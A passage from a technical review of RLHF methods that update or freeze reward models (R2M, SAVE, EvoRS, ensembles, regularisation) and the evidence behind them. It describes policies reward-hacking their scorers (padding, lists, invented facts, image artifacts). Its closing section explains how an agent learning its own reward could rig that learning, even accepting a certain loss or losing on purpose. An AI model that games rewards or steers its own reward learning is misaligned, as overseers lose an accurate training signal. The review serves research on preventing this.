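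People also preferred the best round to ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness and by 54% to 27% on summaries. However, the team chose the best round using the same evaluations. That policy had also been through several rounds of training, and the team didn't run several rounds of PPO with an unmodified reward model for comparison, so the extra training could explain part of the gain. The updated reward model was about as accurate as an ordinary one on held-out pairs from the old data, but nobody tested whether its larger score differences on the new answers were correct.

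### Reading the policy's activations

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, which also gives the reward model the activations from the policy's last layer, one vector for each token of the answer. An attention layer in the reward model combines these vectors into a summary and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. That representation starts with all the weight in the mix, and its share never falls below 60% or 70%, depending on the policy. Training changes only the reward model's attention layer and final scoring layer. Because the policy's activations change during the run, the same answer can receive a different score later even if the reward model's weights stay the same.

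The reward model supplies the labels. For each prompt, the answer it scores highest counts as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. This kind of self-labelling can reinforce a reward model's errors. The hope is that the activations contain information about quality that the reward model lacks. In a check on 200 answers, two preferred or two rejected answers had more similar activations than a preferred and a rejected answer did, especially in the deeper layers.

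A network can become more accurate than the labels it trains on. If the reward model ranks 72% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the activations, the mistakes partly cancel out and the attention layer learns mostly from the correct labels. But if the reward model consistently overrates padding, and padding is detectable in the activations, the layer learns that error just as easily.

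The reported results fit the hopeful case. On 1,024 test pairs, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained attention layer lowered this to about 69%, and training raised it to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

The table gives win rates for policies trained with three versions of the reward model, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

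| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, dialogue (length-adjusted) | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Self-labels, scoring layer only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Self-labels and policy activations (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling alone improved dialogue slightly but made summaries clearly worse. Replacing the activations with random noise cut R2M's dialogue result to 25.4%, so the activations seem to contain useful information.

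R2M also has a loss term meant to spread out the scores within each group. It standardises the scores, converts them to probabilities and rewards low entropy, which favours one answer standing out from the rest. The paper argues that this amplifies only real differences in quality. But standardising removes the scale, so scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03 give the same loss as scores of 1, 2 and 4, even if the smaller differences are only noise.

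*The Flip Side of RLHF* reran R2M with a smaller reward model and found much smaller gains. The length-adjusted win rate rose by 1.1 points with one policy and 0.3 with another, compared with 3.1 and 6.1 in the original experiments with the same algorithm. The two papers used different models, so the smaller gains don't contradict the original result, but they suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the setting.

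### Sorting the policy's answers into good and bad

*The Flip Side of RLHF* proposes SAVE, a method that adds a second output, V(x), to the reward model. V(x) predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above V(x) count as good and those below it as bad, and the update pushes the two groups apart. If all the answers fall on one side, SAVE skips the prompt.

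A filter removes unclear cases. At the start of the run, an answer is used only if it scores at least 1.1 points above or below V(x). That threshold falls to zero by the middle of the run, so the filter removes nothing in the second half.

SAVE assumes that answers far from the predicted average are on the correct side of it. The paper illustrates the benefit with a question whose answer is "Color cinematography". The policy also wrote "Color motion-picture photography", which is equally correct. The two scored 7.47 and 7.72, the lowest and highest in their group, so a method that pairs the extremes would have trained the reward model to prefer one over the other. SAVE predicted an average of 5.38, so it put both answers in the good group and did not train the reward model to prefer either.

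But the true average of that group must lie between 7.47 and 7.72, so the prediction was more than two points too low. An accurate prediction would have put the two answers on opposite sides of it. The filter would have excluded them early in training, but in the second half the update would have pushed their scores apart. Here SAVE avoided a mistake because V(x) was wrong. This may also help explain why the baseline that split each group at its exact mean did so badly.

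SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another. Training the reward model further on existing labelled data gave 76.4%, so the gain from the policy's answers was between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The benchmark most relevant to human judgement is PPE Preference, which consists of votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site. Accuracy on it fell from 68.4% to 67.5% with the first policy and rose to 68.6% with the second. The larger gains were on tests of resisting stylistic bias and judging difficult answers. These are useful skills, but the results don't show that the reward model got better at predicting people's choices.

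### Reusing what people wrote

A stored human critique, unlike a stored comparison, can be used to grade outputs that didn't exist when the person wrote it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy is a judge that reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the one it considers better. Rewarding only the pick is unreliable, because a judge with two options can guess correctly. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model, gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly.

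The method therefore adds a bonus when a language model finds that the policy's critique makes the same main points as the critique a person wrote for that pair. The team checked this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini judged 24 correctly without the human critique and 42 when it could match the main points against it, so most of the reliability came from the human text.

Few datasets include human critiques, so a second network learns to predict the reward and supplies it for data without them. As the policy changes, its new critiques of the pairs that have human critiques receive new rewards, and the second network trains on those rewards. Each update still receives human-derived information about the policy's latest outputs, though no one writes anything new. According to the paper, this does about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

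The method implicitly assumes that a good critique resembles the stored one, so a critique gets no credit for identifying a real flaw that the human critic missed. Policies also tended to game the matching rule when the team counted only how many of the human's points a critique covered, so the team used a score that also penalises extra points.

### Revising the scoring rules

The methods above all adjust a network's weights. In *EvoRS*, the reward comes from a fixed language model that scores answers against written criteria, and the updates change the criteria and the rules for combining scores. Every five training steps, an AI agent examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several revisions. The system rescores the same answers under each revision and adopts the one that best fixes the problem without disturbing scores that were already useful. If none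 does, it keeps the current criteria and rules.

For example, a policy might learn to invent statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence may not be enough, since an answer that does well on the other criteria can still get a high total score. A revision could instead subtract a large penalty for unsupported figures.

This is easier to inspect than a change to billions of weights, because a person can read the new rule. But the agent's judgement that invented statistics are bad comes from its own earlier training. The method assumes that the agent can recognise failures that the scoring model rewards. If the agent shares the scoring model's bias towards a confident tone, it will not flag that bias. Rescoring old answers tests whether a revision has its intended effect, but it can't establish that the effect is desirable.

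EvoRS improved on the starting policy by 2.1 points in writing tests and 4.8 in roleplay tests, and beat four other methods, according to three judge models. Using several judges makes it less likely that the policy had only learned one judge's preferences, though language models may share some preferences.

### When the policy is its own judge

Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, are the extreme case. One model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the preferences implied by its scores. The updated model then repeats the process, so its answers and its scoring change together.

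*The Flip Side of RLHF* reports that this approach improves both instruction following and judgement. That is possible without new labels if the model starts with knowledge it doesn't use consistently. A model that can recognise a clear explanation but writes one only half the time can learn to write them more often, and practice at following instructions may help it follow the instructions for judging. Neither process corrects a false belief that the model holds consistently.

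Later evidence from tasks with known answers is less encouraging, since accuracy eventually collapsed in long runs of both majority voting and self-evaluation. These setups differ from the original self-rewarding method, but the results show that early gains don't guarantee later ones.

A related method treats the meaning a policy expresses most often as the best one. It samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and ranks an answer from the largest group above one from another group. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports results for a reimplementation. On summaries, the method's win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO with a frozen reward model, and it varied a lot between runs. The method also did worse than PPO in two of the other three comparisons. Popular answers are often safe and vague, which may be why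 popularity is a worse guide to a good summary than to a correct answer in arithmetic.

### Who judged the results

| Method | Test of the updated reward | Judge of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Known reward, in the toy problem | The reward model that supplied the labels; GPT-4.1 nano in one experiment, where it also supplied the labels |
| MetaRM | Held-out pairs from the old human comparisons | People and GPT-4 |
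| R2M | Pairs labelled by an AI model | Language models |
| SAVE | Six public benchmarks, one made up of human votes | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Stored critiques | 49 hand-labelled critiques, for the matching rule | Stored human preferences |
| EvoRS | Rescoring of recent answers | Three language models |

None of the papers on OCRM, MetaRM, R2M and SAVE reports the direct test for drift, which compares the updated and original reward models on new human judgements of the policy's answers. The test would need only a modest number of new labels, none of them used for training. If the two models disagreed on a quarter of pairs, 1,000 comparisons would include about 250 disagreements, enough to detect that one model was better if it was right in 60% of them.

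## How much do ensembles and a pull toward the original reward help?

Updating a reward model without new labels can make it worse, and nobody may notice. Two common safeguards also need no new labels. An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Regularisation toward the original reward penalises an updated reward model for moving away from the version trained on human comparisons. Neither adds information about what people want, so they can only limit the damage from errors.

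### Three rules for combining scores

Write r_i for the score that member i of an ensemble gives an output, and k for the number of members. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning these scores into one reward:

mean: m = (1/k) · Σ r_i

minimum: the lowest r_i

mean minus variance: m − λ · (1/k) · Σ (r_i − m)²

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

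| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.10 | 2.0 | 2.09 |
| Y | 4.5, 1.0, 3.8 | 3.10 | 1.0 | 0.81 |

Averaging the scores selects Y, while taking the minimum or penalising variance selects X. These two cautious rules have blocked an exploit if the second model is right about Y, but have rejected the better answer if the other two models are right.

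The variance penalty selects Y here whenever λ is below about 0.44. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) used ensembles of five as a baseline and chose λ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Only 0.5 would have selected X here.

Now suppose all three models overrate Y alike and score it 4.5, 4.4 and 4.6. The mean is 4.5, the minimum is 4.4 and the variance is below 0.01, so every rule picks Y.

The cautious rules can also fail because of the constant c(x), which human comparisons leave undetermined. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores in the table gives 2.0, 5.2 and 2.1 for X and 4.5, 4.0 and 3.8 for Y. The second model still scores X 1.2 points above Y, and the other models' scores are unchanged, but the minimum and the variance penalty both switch to Y. The ranking by mean stays the same, because the constant raises both averages equally.

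Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, make the ensemble members' scores comparable by adding a small multiple of ( r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l) )² to each member's training loss, which keeps the average score of each pair near zero.

### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

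In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, no over-optimisation appeared when answers were scored by the ensemble's minimum or with a penalty for variance across its members. Scoring by the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

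With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

This setup favours ensembles because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent preference for the members to learn, and the gold model that supplied the labels also scored the results. If the gold model and all five members gave high scores to the same flaw in the policy's responses, that flaw would have counted as an improvement.

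Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for summaries and dialogue. In a third task, a trained classifier rewarded factual consistency. To study where the differences between ensemble members come from, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models with different pretraining, and a "finetune ensemble" combines five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

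On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points or less. They differed much more on answers that one of them had picked as the best of several. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked also tended to overrate its choice, while models with different pretraining scored it clearly lower. Larger models showed the same gap.

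Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network probably share errors because they start with the same internal features and learn from the same comparisons. If that network represents "numbered list" and "well organised" in nearly the same way, all five copies might learn to reward lists. A network pretrained with a different seed could represent the two differently.

Best-of-n summaries chosen with the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble beat the supervised policy's outputs 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for an average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so these figures may be too favourable. More over-optimisation showed up when PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, judged the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

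Using a diverse ensemble mattered more here than combining its scores conservatively. Taking the mean score usually performed at or near the top, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This differs from Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels, so neither rule is a safe default for every task.

Some exploits got past every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. On the factual-consistency task, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain a mistake.

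Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, suppose three reward models, trained on answers of up to 100 words, give 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 points per word. A 1,000-word answer would then score 10, 11 and 12 points. The three scores rise with length at different rates, but they all rise, so the minimum does too. With λ = 1, the variance-penalised score would keep rising until about 8,250 words.

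### How many independent opinions does an ensemble contain?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure the effect of shared errors. If k members have errors of equal variance σ² with an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · [ 1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k ].

This equals the variance from k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ ) independent members, which gives an effective size for the ensemble:

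| Correlation between errors | Effective size, 5 members | Effective size, 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only two independent ones.

Optimisation makes this worse because it favours answers whose scores are too high. When a policy writes K answers and the ensemble picks the best-scoring one, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected exaggeration in its score is at most √( 2v log K ), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, replacing one reward model with five lowers this limit by about 23%. Choosing from 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises it by 41%, which more than cancels the reduction.

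They also prove that the members' scores can't reveal an error that all the members share. If every reward model gives padded answers an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if padding were really worth a point. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between members. This fits the household-task experiment, in which comparing several reward models didn't reveal the policy's decline.

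Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside judgement, and that judgement has errors too. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for an ensemble of four real evaluators, using another reward model as the standard. Any random error in that standard looks like an error shared by all four, so the true effective size may be larger. Two good standards with unrelated errors would solve the problem, but such pairs are hard to find. The scores of two candidate standards correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

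For maths problems, a program could supply the true answer. Afrin and Shihab had a very small model write 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct solution. Averaging the scores of five reward models selected a correct solution for 12 problems, taking the minimum score selected one for 13, and the best single reward model selected one for 9. Ensembles beat the average single member by 2.8 percentage points, but no combining rule was reliably better than the plain mean. The main problem was that every rule failed to select a correct solution for most of the 44 problems that had one.

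### Different rewards can miss the same flaw

Combining rewards designed for different purposes might avoid shared errors. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a 1-billion-parameter image generator. One reward, HPS, predicts which image people will prefer. The other uses an object detector to check that the image contains what the prompt describes.

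Training on HPS alone led to garish colours and less accurate scenes, while training on the detector alone led to simple, object-centred pictures that scored worse for aesthetics. Training on both gave steadier and more moderate improvements across the measures, but the colours were still oversaturated. The generator also produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and people merged with animals under every combination of rewards.

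To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such a flaw. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. The detector scored the clean image higher in 46 pairs, the flawed image higher in 13, and both the same in the other 143. When the detector scores both images the same, only HPS determines which one gets the higher combined reward, so the detector can't correct HPS.

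The team then built a reward for this specific flaw, ArtifactReward, using only about 200 example images to refine an instruction that asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. On a separate benchmark, it improved realism much more than another general reward did. Adding the object detector to HPS raised the realism score from 0.45 to 0.48, while adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised it to 0.58. Using all three also gave 0.58. However, adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

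### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five large reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less of both. Members can share one network and have separate scoring layers, or each can add its own small set of trainable weights (LoRA) to a shared network. In a comparison the paper cites, LoRA members resisted exploitation better, which makes sense because members that differ only in the scoring layer have to use the same features.

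Weight averaging goes further and combines several trained reward models into one:

θ_avg = (1/k) · Σ θ_i,

where θ_i is the full set of weights of model i. The best-known version is WARM (weight averaged reward models), introduced by Ramé and colleagues in 2024. The averaged model costs no more to run than a single one. If the models differ only in a linear scoring layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging their outputs. For deep networks it is an approximation.

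The approximation depends on the models having the same starting point. Suppose one network uses its first hidden unit to detect evidence and its second to detect padding, while another does the reverse. Averaging them unit by unit could make both detectors useless. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network usually avoid this because their units keep similar roles, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that these models are also the most likely to share errors. Weight averaging can't use the more diverse pretrain ensembles because their members have different starting points.

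Averaging also discards the members' disagreement, which the minimum and the variance penalty use. Hahm and colleagues tested WARM in experiments on unwanted traits that the policy links to good answers. The trait still spread during PPO, and it spread faster than with two other reward models designed to resist exploitation.

### What happens when the members keep learning?

Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during policy training, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers updated the models along the way. Afrin and Shihab's theory doesn't answer this question either. It allows the search to react to earlier scores only if the errors stay well behaved given everything that has happened so far, and they warn that this condition can fail when the policy and its evaluators change together.

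Two experiments described earlier partly answer this question. Averaging five jointly trained reward networks helped in the two-room grid world, and combining reward models from different rounds of fresh labels helped at the larger of two model sizes. The reward models in both experiments received new labels from outside the loop.

Without such labels, updating can destroy the diversity that the ensemble depends on. If the ensemble labels answers X and Y from the first table using its mean score, Y wins, and all three members train on Y as the preferred answer. The second member originally preferred X by 1.2 points. Under the simple update rule used earlier for self-labels, that preference falls to 0.43 points after one step, and after two steps the member prefers Y by 0.17. All three members now prefer Y, so the minimum must pick Y as well, but they agree only because they trained on the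 label from their own mean score.

A better use of the disagreement over Y is to send the pair to a labeller, as Google DeepMind's online algorithm did. But Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining had made the ensemble's members too similar.

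The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. If joint training doubles every member's scores, the differences between means double but the variances quadruple, so a penalty with the same λ becomes twice as strict relative to the reward. Developers who use this rule during joint training need to control both the offset and the scale of each member's scores.

### A pull toward the original reward

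Regularisation adds a cost for changing the reward model. In the simplest case, the reward model has a single weight w, which started at 1, and the new training data favours 3. The combined loss is

(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²,

and it is lowest at w = (3 + λ) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1 the weight settles at 2, and with λ = 3 it settles at 1.5. If the original value of 1 was right and the new data is misleading, the pull limits the damage. If 3 is right, the pull preserves part of the original error.

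The best strength for the pull depends on how reliable the new data is relative to the original model. If their errors are independent, with variances s² and t² respectively, the expected error is smallest at λ = s²/t². The pull should therefore be strong when updates are based on self-labels or a few noisy comparisons, and weak when human labels are plentiful. The right strength also varies between outputs, because the original reward model is usually reliable on the kind of text that labellers compared and unreliable on what the policy has since learned to write. A uniform pull is likely to be too weak on the familiar text or too strong on the new text.

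The effect of the pull also depends on whether it is toward the original reward model or the previous version. Suppose λ = 1 and each update starts from the previous result, with the new data still favouring a weight of 3. A pull toward the original keeps the weight at 2 however many updates follow. A pull toward the previous version lets the weight move to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and so on toward 3, so it slows drift but doesn't limit how far it goes.

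### Four ways to apply the pull

A real reward model has billions of weights, and developers have to choose what to keep close to the original. In the table, θ stands for the current weights, r for the current scores and h for the internal activations. A subscript 0 marks the original versions.

| What the term holds | Term added to the loss | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | λ · ‖θ − θ_0‖² | Scores that are sensitive to small changes in the weights |
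| Scores on a fixed set of outputs | λ · average of ( r(x, y) − r_0(x, y) )² | The weights, and the scores of all other outputs |
| Fit to the original comparisons | λ · average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) | Anything consistent with the old human choices |
| Hidden states | λ · average of ‖h − h_0‖² | The scoring layer on top |

A plain penalty on the weights treats every weight alike, although some matter far more than others. Elastic weight consolidation, which *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes as the canonical method of this type, replaces the penalty with

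λ · Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_0,j)²,

where F_j measures how important weight j was for the earlier task. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the usual measure for the preference loss is the average over old comparisons of σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) times the squared difference in feature j, where m is the margin. A feature on which the old pairs never differed has F_j = 0, so its weight can move freely. This is sensible, since the old labels contain no evidence about that feature. But it also means that the penalty offers no protection there if the updates are wrong.

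Holding the scores on a fixed set of outputs acts directly on what the policy is trained to maximise, and can keep the scale of the scores from drifting, at least on those outputs. As written, it also penalises harmless changes in the constant c(x). Developers can avoid this by holding the difference between two scores for the same prompt instead. The choice of outputs matters because the original reward model's errors can be preserved along with its sound judgements. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the original model was right to score A above B but wrong to score C above A. Holding C's score as well as the difference between A and B would therefore preserve the error that the policy exploits.

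Replaying the original comparisons ties the reward model to what people chose rather than to an earlier network's scores, so it can help correct pairs that the original reward model misjudged. The evidence for replay is the strongest of the four. Without the old human comparisons, the reward model trained on GPT-4 reference answers did little better than chance at predicting people's choices, and MetaRM depends on such comparisons too. But replay needs enough weight, since the HalfCheetah reward models kept their early comparisons and still failed on new policies.

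### ANCHOR and the hidden states

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested a penalty on hidden states, called ANCHOR. For each answer, they compare the final-layer activations of the reward model with those of a frozen copy of the same network from before reward training:

D = Σ_t ‖ h_t − h_0,t ‖² / ( d · T ),

where the sum covers the T tokens of the answer and d is the number of activations per token. The training loss is the preference loss plus λ times D for both answers in the pair.

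The frozen copy is a pretrained language model that was never trained to score anything, so ANCHOR as tested preserves general features rather than an original reward. In joint training, developers could replace that copy with the original reward model, but the scores could still change. The scoring layer could change its weight on a feature from +1 to −1, which could reverse the model's preferences without changing any hidden state. To prevent this, developers would need to add a second term for the scores or freeze the scoring layer.

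The experiments tested whether a reward model trained on one set of preferences works on others. A small reward model learned from existing preference labels and then labelled more pairs to train a larger one. The table shows the larger model's gain in accuracy over the small one, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
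|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Mixing the starting and trained weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every form of restraint improved accuracy on the two unfamiliar datasets. ANCHOR had the best overall balance, though the weight penalty did better on UltraFeedback. Across the main experiments, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other training methods. It added about 14% to training time in one representative run.

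Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, the strength of the pull, from 0.01 down to 0.0001. Results improved with each reduction, so an even smaller value might have done better. The penalty couldn't fix every mismatch between datasets. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty's strength or layer didn't solve this.

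These results make it plausible that a similar penalty would reduce forgetting when a reward model trains on a narrow stream of new outputs. But each reward model in the experiments trained once on a fixed dataset. Le and colleagues tested choosing the best of four answers but left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't do the same job

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but it does not limit how high an updated reward model can score an output, as the earlier example with output C showed.

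A pull on the reward model toward its original state has the opposite weakness. At its strongest, it keeps the reward model unchanged, so the policy can exploit the original errors as it could with any frozen reward model. A run may therefore need both.

Both penalties preserve the faults of whatever they pull toward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where a strong KL pull toward a weak initial model can move the outputs back toward that model's low quality.

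Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a penalty that falls between the two. It acts on the policy, but it measures distance in the reward model's internal representation. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of that representation for the supervised policy's outputs, the distance is

√( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that GPT-4 identified as exploits were usually far from the rest, while normal outputs from the trained policy stayed close. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this distance can flag an unusual output even if every reward model gives it a high score. It also lets the policy reword an answer if both versions have similar representations in the reward model, whereas a KL penalty on token probabilities would discourage such rewording.

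In joint training, each update to the reward model can change the representation this penalty relies on, so the distance may grow or shrink for an answer that hasn't changed. Developers would have to recompute μ and Σ after each update or measure the distance with a frozen copy of the reward model.

### Few tests during joint training

Very few studies directly test a pull toward the original reward while the policy and the reward model train together. Most of the evidence for penalties on weights, scores and hidden states comes from other settings. An informative test would run the same joint training with and without the pull, then compare the resulting reward models on new human judgements.

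The closest case is preference-based reward repair, whose loss penalises corrections wherever the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. But that original reward was a hand-written formula, and the method received new simulated labels throughout, so we can't attribute the good results to the penalty alone.

Recent methods for language models mostly don't use such a pull. The joint objective in *The Flip Side of RLHF* includes a KL penalty on the policy but no term that keeps the reward model near its original version. Its reward model still improved on average, so a pull isn't always necessary, but adding one to the baseline whose accuracy collapsed would have been a useful test. The extra loss term in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* doesn't keep the scores near their original values either, though that method limits change by training only two layers.

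*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned bonus to the reward, computed from numerical representations of the prompt and response. It compares representations from a frozen copy of the policy with those from the policy as it trains. If the bonus changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, a representation that moves by a distance d can change the bonus by up to L · d, even for identical text. A frozen copy removes this source of drift, although the bonus function can still change through its own training. The final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 90.8% with the frozen copy and 87.1% with the changing policy.

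This seems to conflict with R2M, which improved its reward model by giving it the current policy's activations. But R2M gave most of the weight to the reward model's own representation, and at every step it retrained the layers that process the activations. Perhaps a reward model can use information from a changing policy as long as its scores depend mostly on something stable, but neither paper tested this by varying only the balance between the two.

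## When is it better to keep the critic fixed?

The stronger the pull toward the original reward, the less an updated reward model moves, and freezing it is the limit where it doesn't move at all. Most RLHF runs already freeze the reward model, which has benefits beyond convenience. A frozen reward gives training a steady target and takes less compute. Developers can also inspect it before the run, and the policy can't change it. A few recent methods freeze the value function too, but the reasons for doing so are different.

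### A target that stays in place

A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score, so the landlord summary scores 1.5 at every step of the run. If the average score rises, the policy's outputs must have changed, whereas in joint training the scoring may have changed instead. The value function is also easier to learn, because the correct prediction changes only when the policy does.

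Keeping the reward model fixed is most useful when developers have no new information about the policy's latest outputs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* argues that a fixed reward model makes distribution shift and reward hacking worse, and a fixed model can certainly keep making the same errors. But the shift comes from the policy, and updating the reward model counters it only if the update adds information about the new outputs. The online algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* had fresh labels for every batch, and it did much better than training against a finished reward model.

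Freezing the reward model also makes it easier to audit. Developers can test it on padded, flattering or false answers before the run, knowing that the policy will train against the same network. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) builds on this by trying to predict how a change to the reward model will affect the policy. The project trained its reward models with the same settings, random seed and data order, so differences between them come from the edited training data. Its reinforcement learning runs used about 2,950 GPU-hours, while training the reward models, sampling and scoring used fewer than 100. Testing a reward model beforehand therefore takes little compute compared with a failed run. If the reward model also changed during training, a forecast would have to predict those changes too.

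An audit can only cover outputs that somebody thought to test. Wang and colleagues' two reward models were equally accurate on held-out preferences, but policies trained with one learned to invent facts, while those trained with the other learned to stop answering. Joint training can also be reproducible if developers save every version of the reward model, but they lose the chance to inspect the later versions before the policy trains on them.

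*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, is a practical example of training with a frozen reward model. The team used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a length penalty from its scores. They found that it had difficulty scoring answers to one dataset's more complex prompts consistently, and they trained the released model on prompts from another dataset. Every five steps, they also scored the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts, but they used the same reward model, so this check would miss over-optimisation.

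### Can an agent choose its own reward?

If the policy's behaviour affects what the reward model learns, the policy might raise its score by steering the learning instead of improving its outputs. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this risk for an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it.

Write h for the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives each history a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R|h). The reward function that an agent with policy π can expect to learn is

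Σ_h P(h|π) · Σ_R P(R|h) · R.

The process is *unriggable* if, whatever has happened so far, this expectation is the same for every policy π, and *riggable* otherwise.

*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment, μ, so that the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change them:

P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) · P(μ|h).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. The type of learning process depends on what the parents would say:

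| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, on either career with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each independently says either career with equal probability | Decides the career when they disagree, but the odds are 50:50 either way | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

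In the last case, the child asks the mother because banking is worth more. Now suppose that asking her reduces the reward by one point, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her lowers the reward under both reward functions, from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor. The agent accepts this certain loss to influence which reward function it learns.

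An unriggable process can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets the point when the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

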